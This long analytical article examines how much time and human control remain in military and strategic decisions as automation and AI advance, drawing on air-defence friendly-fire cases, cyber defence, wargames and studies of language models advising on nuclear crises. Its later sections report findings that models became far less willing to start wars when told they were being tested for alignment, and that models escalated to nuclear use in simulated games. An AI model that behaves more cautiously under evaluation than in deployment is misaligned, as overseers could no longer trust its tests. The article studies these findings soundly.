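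Anthropic sued over the government's measures. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. According to a C4ISRNET headline from around 1 October, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. A losing party can normally ask for a rehearing or appeal to the Supreme Court. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so even a win for Anthropic would not create a general rule that a person must approve a strike.

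### Which rules take time

| Rule | Who is bound | Step that needs a person | Minimum time or understanding | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Review of most new autonomous weapons; target selection only if the weapon is semi-autonomous | No time; operators must understand the weapon | The defence secretary or deputy |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The US executive branch | Critical actions in informing and carrying out the president's decision | None | The administration in office |
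| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | The US government, as a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's nuclear decision | None | Congress, by a new law |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Both governments, politically | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Either government |
| General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Varies; human control in general terms | None | The Assembly, by vote |
| Geneva guiding principles, 2019 | Nobody | None in particular; people stay responsible | None | The convention's members, by consensus |
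| Anthropic's proposed contract limit | The Pentagon, when using Claude | Selecting and attacking targets | None | Both parties to the contract |

The posture review is the text most likely to slow a decision during a crisis, because it requires human involvement in warning and execution as well as in the president's choice. The defence act protects human involvement in a smaller part of this process. The US–China statement rules out letting a machine decide on its own to launch, but a leader who approved a machine's recommendation in ten seconds would still comply with the statement.

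Directive 3000.09 mainly delays a weapon's entry into service. After that, it can leave a commander responsible for attacks that nobody approved individually. The Geneva principles only assign responsibility. This can still slow decisions, because an officer who expects to answer for a mistake may take longer to check each target, but superiors can shorten that time by asking for more targets.

None of these texts sets a minimum time for review, but the Pentagon does set maximum times for some reviews. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. In the reviews that precede a weapon's use, anyone who rejects a request must now sign a written explanation. Commanders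 have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memorandum does not change the rules for firing these weapons.

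## Deciding in advance and letting machines act

Most rules on human control let a person decide before a crisis begins. *Pre-delegation* is authority granted in advance, so that a subordinate or a machine may act without asking again. It moves a human step from during the crisis to before it.

### Writing the decision down beforehand

Suppose a warship's captain expects a missile attack overnight and sets the air-defence computer to fire at anything within 30 kilometres that is heading for the ship at an altitude below 50 metres and a speed above 250 metres a second, and is not sending a friendly identification signal. The order expires at dawn, and until then nobody has to approve individual shots. But a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder, the radio that sends the signal, would also meet these conditions.

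American ships with the Aegis combat system can work much this way. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how their crews write "doctrine statements" that specify which kinds of radar track the system may engage and how much it may do without approval.

Armies have long delegated decisions to people too. Under mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues trace to the Prussian army, a commander sets an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. President Eisenhower went much further in the late 1950s, when he authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons against an attack if there was no time to reach him. A human subordinate who knows the purpose of an order can see that it no longer fits the situation, whereas the captain's computer fires at whatever meets its conditions.

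In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) distinguish "management by consent" from "management by exception", which correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. They prefer consent because it keeps the operator thinking, and accept management by exception only when there is almost no time to respond. Their article proposes designs and experiments but reports no results.

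### Why air defence leaves only seconds

Ships often have very little time to react to a missile that flies just above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 40 seconds.

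The crew cannot use all 40 seconds. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, a distance the missile reaches after 33 seconds. If the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, it must leave by second 28. If the radar and computer take 8 seconds to establish a track and the launcher takes 3 to fire, an officer has 17 seconds to decide. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has about 4 seconds for each.

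An officer who uses all 17 seconds also gives up the chance of a second shot. If the system fires as soon as it has a track, the first interceptor meets the missile about 12 kilometres out, leaving just enough time to launch another if it misses. These round numbers don't describe any real ship, but they show why a navy might want automatic fire even when a person could act in time. The case for automatic fire is simpler for Phalanx, the last-ditch gun, because it reaches only about 1.5 kilometres and the missile crosses that distance in two seconds.

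Defenders on land have more time against ballistic missiles. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. Defenders have only part of that time to decide, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

### What the operator does in automatic mode

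Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described this as automated operation with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Such an override puts the operator "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", because the system can fire without the operator's approval.

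In automatic mode, the crew still adds outside information, such as whether friendly aircraft are due, and applies the rules of engagement. But Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the mode gives operators few chances to influence what the system does.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard posed little risk to airliners or friendly jets, but Patriot works lower down, among all kinds of aircraft, where its firing rules proved "brittle", Hawley's term for unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews to leave automatic mode off. In 1991, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for step-by-step human control,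 and the Army came to rely on it.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot crews engaged all nine, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in 2 out of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

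On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024). They fired, and both airmen died. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt.

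Commanders reacted to the Tornado loss by adding a human step. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare to fire. Because a battery under the headquarters was still in automatic mode, it fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor used its seeker to home in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

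The new step failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. The crews had learned to trust the system, and their drills rewarded procedure over judgement. A general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks the Army was wrong to recommend a reprimand for the officer, since the crews had done what their training taught them.

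The Defense Science Board lists wider causes. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises for years, and batteries had weak links to other radars. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing also cited jammed communications and some "atrophied" skills. Above all, the settings did not suit the war. Automatic fire made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft, even a one-in-a-million error would probably happen at least once.

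After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before the Air Force could approve a shot. No more ballistic missiles came after the change. The Army also changed its training so that crews would question the system's classifications, but Hawley found in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

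### When people decide

People chose to fire when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships when the airliner appeared on its radar, and the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They decided to shoot four minutes after it appeared.

Aegis's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* traces part of the mistake to the display, which gave altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times in the middle of a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. The software may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US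 Navy aircraft landing elsewhere, so that a crew member who asked about the old number got the wrong plane's data.

Even with correct altitude data, Aegis would have reached the same result by itself if its doctrine statement ignored whether a target was climbing. The crew also had four minutes, which is long by the standards of missile defence, and might have used the time better with a clearer screen.

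More recently, on 2 March 2026, Kuwait's forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command at first said only that Kuwaiti air defences were responsible, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026), a Romanian report citing The Wall Street Journal, says that one Kuwaiti pilot misidentified the jets and fired three missiles. If so, a person misidentified friendly aircraft three times, the same kind of mistake that Patriot made.

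### Automatic cyber defence

Automatic response is already routine in computer networks. Security software blocks suspicious addresses, disconnects infected machines and suspends accounts under rules that staff set earlier. The Cipher Brief argues for also letting AI install fixes for software flaws without waiting for a reviewer. Its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028.

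Government figures support the need for defenders to act quickly more than the claim that they have less and less time. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that attackers had used less than 4 per cent of all known flaws. They exploited 42 per cent of those on the day of disclosure and half within two days. So a typical exploited flaw already left defenders almost no time in 2021, when the tracker's average was about a year. The two findings are compatible because a few flaws that attackers pick up years later can greatly raise an average. But then much of the fall in the tracker's average could come from those late cases disappearing, and a projection to one minute would be of little use to defenders.

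CISA's figures also show that most flaws do not need a response at machine speed. Even after a flaw is first exploited somewhere in the world, a particular network may have hours or weeks before it is attacked.

AI can write software repairs quickly. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average. Those systems are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better. It is harder to tell from a competition whether a repair breaks something else.

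On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers, which installed it automatically. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, some over several days, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The Cipher Brief rightly calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. This case suggests testing whether an action is reversible before treating it as such, and trying it on a few machines first.

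Isolating one's own computer affects mainly oneself, but automatically striking back at the source of an attack could harm uninvolved people, because attackers usually work through other people's machines. The source could be a hospital in a third country.

### When both sides act automatically

Two sets of rules can each be sensible alone but dangerous together. Suppose one country's drones jam any radar that tracks them, and the other country's air defences treat jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drone down. The first country's missile batteries have orders to fire at any site that shoots down a drone. One drone that strays over a border could then set off jamming, a shootdown and a missile strike within a couple of minutes, before either head of government has joined a call. Each country can test its own rules for years without finding the problem, because the other side's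 rules are secret.

White and others have compared this danger with the Flash Crash of 2010. The way that crash ended matters as much as its cause. According to the two federal agencies that investigated, the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

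Neither remedy exists between hostile states. But weapons are slower than trades. Missiles take minutes to fly, and batteries run out. A system that shoots only at objects heading towards it cannot keep an exchange going by itself, so two ships with Phalanx guns could sit 30 kilometres apart indefinitely without either gun firing. The danger comes mainly from rules that permit attacks on the other side's launchers, bases or networks.

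A government can build its own pause into such rules by limiting the number of shots, letting permissions expire, or requiring a person's approval before the machine moves to a more serious kind of action. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose compulsory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. An enemy who learned the limits could exploit them, for example by sending cheap decoys until the permitted shots ran out. Even so, one-sided restraint may be worthwhile. In a tabletop game run by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused or cheated, because this would make accidents and unwanted escalation less likely (Breaking Defense, 2024).

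### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

The best-known attempt to explore such a crisis is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND. The players represented China, the United States and America's allies in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. China left more of its decisions to AI but still had people aboard its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent more uncrewed vehicles.

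An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves. Japan and the United States held an exercise near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous to show resolve. China only watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, Chinese submarines and drones tried to keep civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down.

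Nobody had died until Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets. The allies withdrew with losses, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, though, the worst steps seem to have come more from people misjudging what a move meant than from machines reacting to one another in seconds. China could think that destroying uncrewed vehicles was a low-risk step, while the allies saw it as the point at which they had to respond. RAND concludes that escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are at the front, and most likely when machines decide and people are at the front. But the cautious arrangement also had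 a drawback, since it left the allies responding to China's moves.

This was one game with imagined technology, and its result depended on who was playing. It can suggest how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled design from early 2023, in which experienced national-security staff played crisis games with randomly varied information about a rival's use of AI. This design isolates how people react to a rival's AI, but it doesn't test how two sides' AI systems would interact. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) used AI players for two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis and concluded that the source of AI escalation is not yet known.

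### Which decisions people can make in advance

Pre-delegation works best when sensors can measure the conditions, the right response hardly varies, and people can test the rule many times before relying on it. A missile heading for a ship and a program that has started encrypting every file on a server both come close to meeting these criteria.

| Decision | What the machine would have to recognise | If it is wrong | Can people fix the rule beforehand? |
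|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an infected computer | Known patterns of activity | Lost work, usually recoverable | Mostly |
| Shoot down an incoming missile | Speed, course, height and identity | Possibly a friendly or civilian aircraft | Yes, where few aircraft fly |
| Strike the launcher that fired it | Who fired, and on whose orders | Deaths and probable retaliation | Only within a war already under way |
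| Start or widen a war | The enemy's intent and what would follow | Possibly catastrophe | Mostly not |

Sensors can't detect whether a government meant to attack or would back down if given a day. The right response also depends on things that change from week to week, such as what allies will support and what the responding government is trying to achieve. Wars are too rare and too different to test a rule for starting them. An enemy who worked out the rule could stay just short of its threshold, and a third party could try to trigger it.

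Governments make some commitments in advance, partly to deter attacks, and the Soviet Perimeter system took that idea furthest. Most governments keep some discretion over how they respond. NATO's mutual-defence clause obliges each member to respond to an attack on another, but only with "such action as it deems necessary". Kennedy used similar discretion when he chose not to bomb the missile site that had shot down a U-2 over Cuba. A machine programmed to retaliate as his advisers had planned would have bombed the site the day before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles.

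Leaders can also leave automatic weapons switched off. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects American policymakers to limit the use of autonomous weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. A blockade leaves time for people to decide, so policymakers would lose little by limiting these weapons.

### Writing, testing and revising the rules

Pre-delegation saves human time during a crisis but adds work before it. People must choose the thresholds, anticipate cases such as a friendly jet with a broken transponder, and run exercises that include them. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the stage when designers settle the basic concept. The people who will use the system often have little say by then. Jaffe recalled that, for Aegis, the Navy reviewed the written requirements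 and then came for a single meeting of a few hours.

People must keep revising a system's settings after it enters service, because the situation changes. The Patriot settings used in 2003 were suited to a different war, and the hurried correction after the loss of a Tornado aircraft contributed to the next loss. Revision is also a human step, and during a crisis it takes as long as people need to notice the problem, agree on a change and make sure every crew understands it.

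Sometimes a correction exists but arrives too late. Patriot's clock lost accuracy when the system ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for about 100 hours failed to track an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, a day before the new software reached Dhahran.

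## Whether people will stay in strategic decisions as AI improves

Rules written in advance suit missile defence far better than questions of war and peace, so people still make strategic decisions. One reason is doubt that a machine would decide well. Suppose a government removed that doubt with an AI system that analysed foreign leaders, armies and weapons better than any team of officials. The system could produce an assessment, a recommendation and a draft order within a minute. Almost all the remaining decision time would then be the leader's own reading, discussion and thought. How much of that time is kept depends on the other reasons for having a person make the decision.

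### Authority and blame

Constitutions and laws give the power to start or end a war to particular offices, and an AI does not gain that power by giving good advice. A machine can't stand for election, face a court or resign. Legislatures could change the law, but they would be giving away some of their own power. This reason for keeping a person in the decision should therefore remain however much AI improves.

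The law rarely sets a minimum time for the decision, but fear of blame slows leaders down, because someone who may have to explain a war to an inquiry has a reason to ask questions first. Today a leader who went to war because a computer recommended it would look reckless. But if the computer had been right for years, a leader who ignored its advice and then lost the war would look worse. The public would still want a named person to hold responsible, but fear of blame could then push that person to follow the computer's advice.

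### Leaders' wish to stay in charge

People who have spent their careers pursuing power are unlikely to hand their most important decisions to software, however good it is. They have delegated such decisions mainly for cases in which they expected to be dead or out of reach, as Eisenhower did when he authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance.

AI could let a leader rule with less help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end this dependence. In a crisis, the leader could then decide without ministers, generals or staff officers. Decisions would be much faster, because the leader would have nobody to persuade. But the leader would also lose the kind of advisers who talked Kennedy out of the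 air strike he favoured on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis.

A leader who keeps control may also ignore good advice. The Forethought paper observes that officials often choose advisers based on personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology, and that they might follow even superhuman advice only when they like it.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in "Prediction and Judgment" (2022) that AI makes people more important in war, because even with better predictions, someone still has to judge how much each possible outcome matters.

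Even a perfect estimate of a strike's chance of success would not show whether to order it, because the decision also depends on how bad failure would be compared with how good success would be. Let p be the probability of success, B the benefit of success and H the harm from failure, both compared with waiting. The strike is worth ordering if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means p must exceed H/(B + H). Suppose AI correctly estimates p at 92 per cent. A leader who considers failure nine times as bad as success is good would order the strike, because the threshold is 90 per cent. A leader who considers it 19 times as bad would wait, because the threshold is 95 per cent.

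Some of what people call judgement is prediction. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that require human insight and empathy. But judging whether the adversary will back down means predicting what it will do, and a good enough machine might do that better than a diplomat. As AI improves, the values behind a decision may become the only part that people alone can supply.

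Software could come to supply those as well. To recommend one option over another, it has to weigh lives, money and the chance of winning. This is one way the line between prediction and judgement blurs, as Johnson warned. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured the weights that 20 language models gave to five features of a possible war. He asked each model to answer as a country's leader how willing it was to attack to change another government's policy. He varied whether the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were high or low. The probability of success affected the answers most in 17 of the models, and civilian deaths in the other three, though no minister or voter had chosen those priorities.

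Leaders could state beforehand how much weight they give each value, but people often find out what they value only by arguing about real options. A system could instead infer those weights from a leader's past decisions, but hardly any leader has made decisions about nuclear war. The case for leaving value judgements to people doesn't weaken as AI improves. But leaders can make those judgements only if the advice shows which values led to the recommendation and there is time to dispute them.

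### Threats and promises

A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and the enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear exchange after deterrence had failed. An automatic system could remove that doubt, which is one reason to take people out of the decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

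Ending a crisis also requires promises. Khrushchev had to trust Kennedy's private promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey. A machine that retaliates under fixed rules can't generate such an offer. A more capable one could, but the other government would still want to know whether the government using it would honour the deal.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers how AI could bind both sides to an agreement. Two countries might agree to restrict their automated forces in a way that each could verify, or have a neutral "treaty bot" enforce an agreement. Verification is difficult because a government that showed an enemy its military software would reveal how to defeat it, and could change the software the next day. If AI eventually solved this problem, a commitment enforced by AI might be more credible than a politician's promise. Credibility is therefore a weak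 long-term reason for keeping people in the loop, although they remain useful while governments trust one another's software even less than one another's leaders.

### Checking advice that nobody can match

Leaders check their staff's advice by asking for reasons and comparing them with what other experts think. That works less well when the adviser knows more than all the experts. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an article on military decisions with unexplainable AI, begins with a plan that seems certain to fail by every standard a commander has learned. Its example is General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which Grant moved his army past the city and crossed the Mississippi below it, against the advice of his trusted subordinate William Sherman, and won. An officer who rejects every recommendation that looks wrong will reject some brilliant ones.

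People could trust an AI because of its track record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. The Forethought paper suggests that AI could earn trust by forecasting events that people can later check, and that this trust might extend to questions with no clear answer. A system that has answered 300 independent questions without a mistake probably errs less than 1 per cent of the time on questions of that kind. But whether to start a war is a different kind of question from where a convoy will go, and nobody can build a record that long on decisions to start wars.

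Tests can also mislead. Chupilkin repeated his questions with one extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it fell in all 20 models. In Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 models, up from three, mainly because domestic support and the chances of success counted for less.

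Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the sentence was unusually blunt. Still, a ministry that announced such a test might buy a model that acts more cautiously in the test than it would in a crisis. The ministry could reduce this risk by asking the model the same questions with and without any sign of a test.

Better AI could explain its advice more clearly, and a second system could check that advice for errors. But a persuasive explanation can be false, and systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. Checking the advice also becomes harder as the AI's abilities move further beyond those of its users. This gives a government more reason to want a person in the loop, even though that person is less able to contribute.

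### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out how current models would behave by having them play a crisis or advise on one. Besides Payne and Chupilkin, two groups published such studies in 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models to advise real countries on nuclear policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models a single move in a game and varied the language.

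| Study | Models | Amount of play | Result | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation | None |
| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 | Roughly 3,200 runs in the main test | Launch rates from 0 to 100%, depending on model, situation and language | None |
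| Chupilkin | 20, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 12,800 judgements | Average willingness to start a war of 20.7 out of 100, or 7.3 when told of a test | None |

In Payne's games, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight that conceded something, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game's random accidents escalated the action it had chosen.

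The game's rules rewarded escalation, which helps to explain the 95 per cent figure. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne notes that threats rarely made an opponent back down. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a signal, the other side reduced its escalation only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If AI advisers behaved this way in real crises, a short deadline would make their advice more dangerous just as people had less time to check it. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines.

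Jensen and colleagues obtained much calmer results, partly because they measured nuclear use per answer, whereas Payne counted games that contained at least one use. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's games rewarded escalation and the opponent was escalating too. In Jensen's study, a model recommended one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and recommended using it much less often.

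Such advice often changed when a question was repeated, which is the most useful finding for anyone thinking of relying on it. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could ask a hundred times in a few minutes, but its leaders would still have to decide what to do if the answers split 60 to 40. Consistency also did not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

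The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Touchent tested a narrower case, a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins at once with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and situation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The rate had been 40 per cent without any instruction to reason in English,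 so the model was responding to more than the choice of language.

Two studies from 2024 started much of this work, using models that are now well out of date. Rivera and colleagues had eight AI "nations" respond to one another for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all the models were prone to sudden escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, which the 2026 studies did not do. They gave 214 national-security experts and several models a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. Payne describes those models as "significantly more aggressive", which is stronger than the study's own wording.

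### What simulated play cannot show

Payne's study had no human players, so its 95 per cent rate can't show that models are more warlike than people. Officers playing under the same rules might have escalated too. Payne calls the rate high by historical standards, but his game awarded territory for choosing the more violent option, which no real crisis has done. He also warns that eighty years without nuclear use in a great-power crisis may partly reflect luck.

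The studies also don't show how people respond to the advice. A president might dismiss a reckless recommendation or become more willing to accept the next most violent option. Testing this would require comparing human decision-makers with and without an AI adviser, and Jensen and colleagues call for such research.

Fixed lists of options leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, asking for more information or sending a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed tended to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The omitted actions are among the slowest parts of a real decision, so a game without them is weak evidence of how long a crisis would take,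 and even Payne's deadlines are measured in turns rather than minutes.

Results also go out of date quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon. A military system with its own instructions and secret data could also behave differently from any public model. For now, the models' answers vary, which is a good reason to have people review them. Better models may give answers that vary less, which would weaken that reason even if the advice were consistently wrong.

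### A faster rival

A War Room podcast page, published by the US Army War College, makes the case against keeping people in these decisions: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." The page accompanies a discussion of the work of Hill and Gerras, who reject the common argument that people and machines must do better together than either would alone because each has abilities the other lacks. They reply that the combination can do worse if the human part is too slow for the rest.

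They describe a battlefield full of sensors and uncrewed weapons, where a recommendation reflects the battle at one moment. By the time an officer approves it, the target may have moved and other machines may have acted, so the next decision starts from a picture that is already wrong. The delays then compound. The three responses to overload that they predict, including approving recommendations in bundles, would leave people only appearing to be in control.

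This applies only partly to decisions on war and peace. A government makes few such decisions, and a rival that decides in a minute still needs time to move its forces. Hill and Gerras limit their claim to high-intensity war and accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings.

Their argument fits better where a rival could achieve something important before a cabinet meets, such as seizing an island in four hours or destroying missiles and command posts that the defender cannot replace. Leaders who fear this have a reason to delegate the response. They can also reduce the need for speed by hiding or dispersing their forces, as nuclear powers do with submarines. The time people can take to decide therefore depends on what would survive the first few hours as well as on how fast the machines are.

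*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a more general pressure, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It illustrates this with a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology sped up and people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. According to the paper, human brains and institutional schedules are likely to limit good decision-making even with superintelligent advisers.

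Faster research would not make every crisis faster, since ships would still take days to cross an ocean. But new weapons could arrive before governments had worked out rules for them. The paper warns that competition could lead people to hand more and more functions to AI without ever choosing the end result.

The paper uses "delegation" to mean postponing some of humanity's problems until a well-behaved superintelligence can help solve them. It does not recommend leaving war decisions to machines. It argues against postponing problems that will arise too early for this, or that need treaties and institutions which take years to build. One of its remedies is to slow the fastest period of AI progress to give people more time to respond.

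### When human review lowers quality

War Room's *Beyond Intuition* presents another claim by Hill and Gerras, that human intuition is not essential. If the machine is usually right, a person who reviews its advice can make the results worse.

Suppose an AI adviser is right in 95 of 100 decisions. A leader who reviews its advice catches two of its five mistakes but also overrules six of its good recommendations. That leaves 91 right decisions, four fewer than without the review, which also takes time. If the adviser improves to 99, a leader who catches its only mistake but overrules two good recommendations lowers the total to 98. As the adviser improves, the leader has to overrule it more selectively to avoid making the results worse.

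Counting decisions this way, though, treats every mistake as equally bad. If starting an unnecessary war does 20 times as much harm as wrongly postponing a justified attack, preventing two such wars outweighs the harm of six such delays. This favours letting a person refuse a recommendation to attack, but not order an attack against the machine's advice. The advantage shrinks when an attack is already under way, because delay may then do as much harm as a wrong order.

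Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a person using AI built only for decision support. That seems possible, since frightened or angry leaders can be cruel. But someone has to choose how heavily the AI weighs those risks, and Chupilkin found that one sentence can change the weights a model applies.

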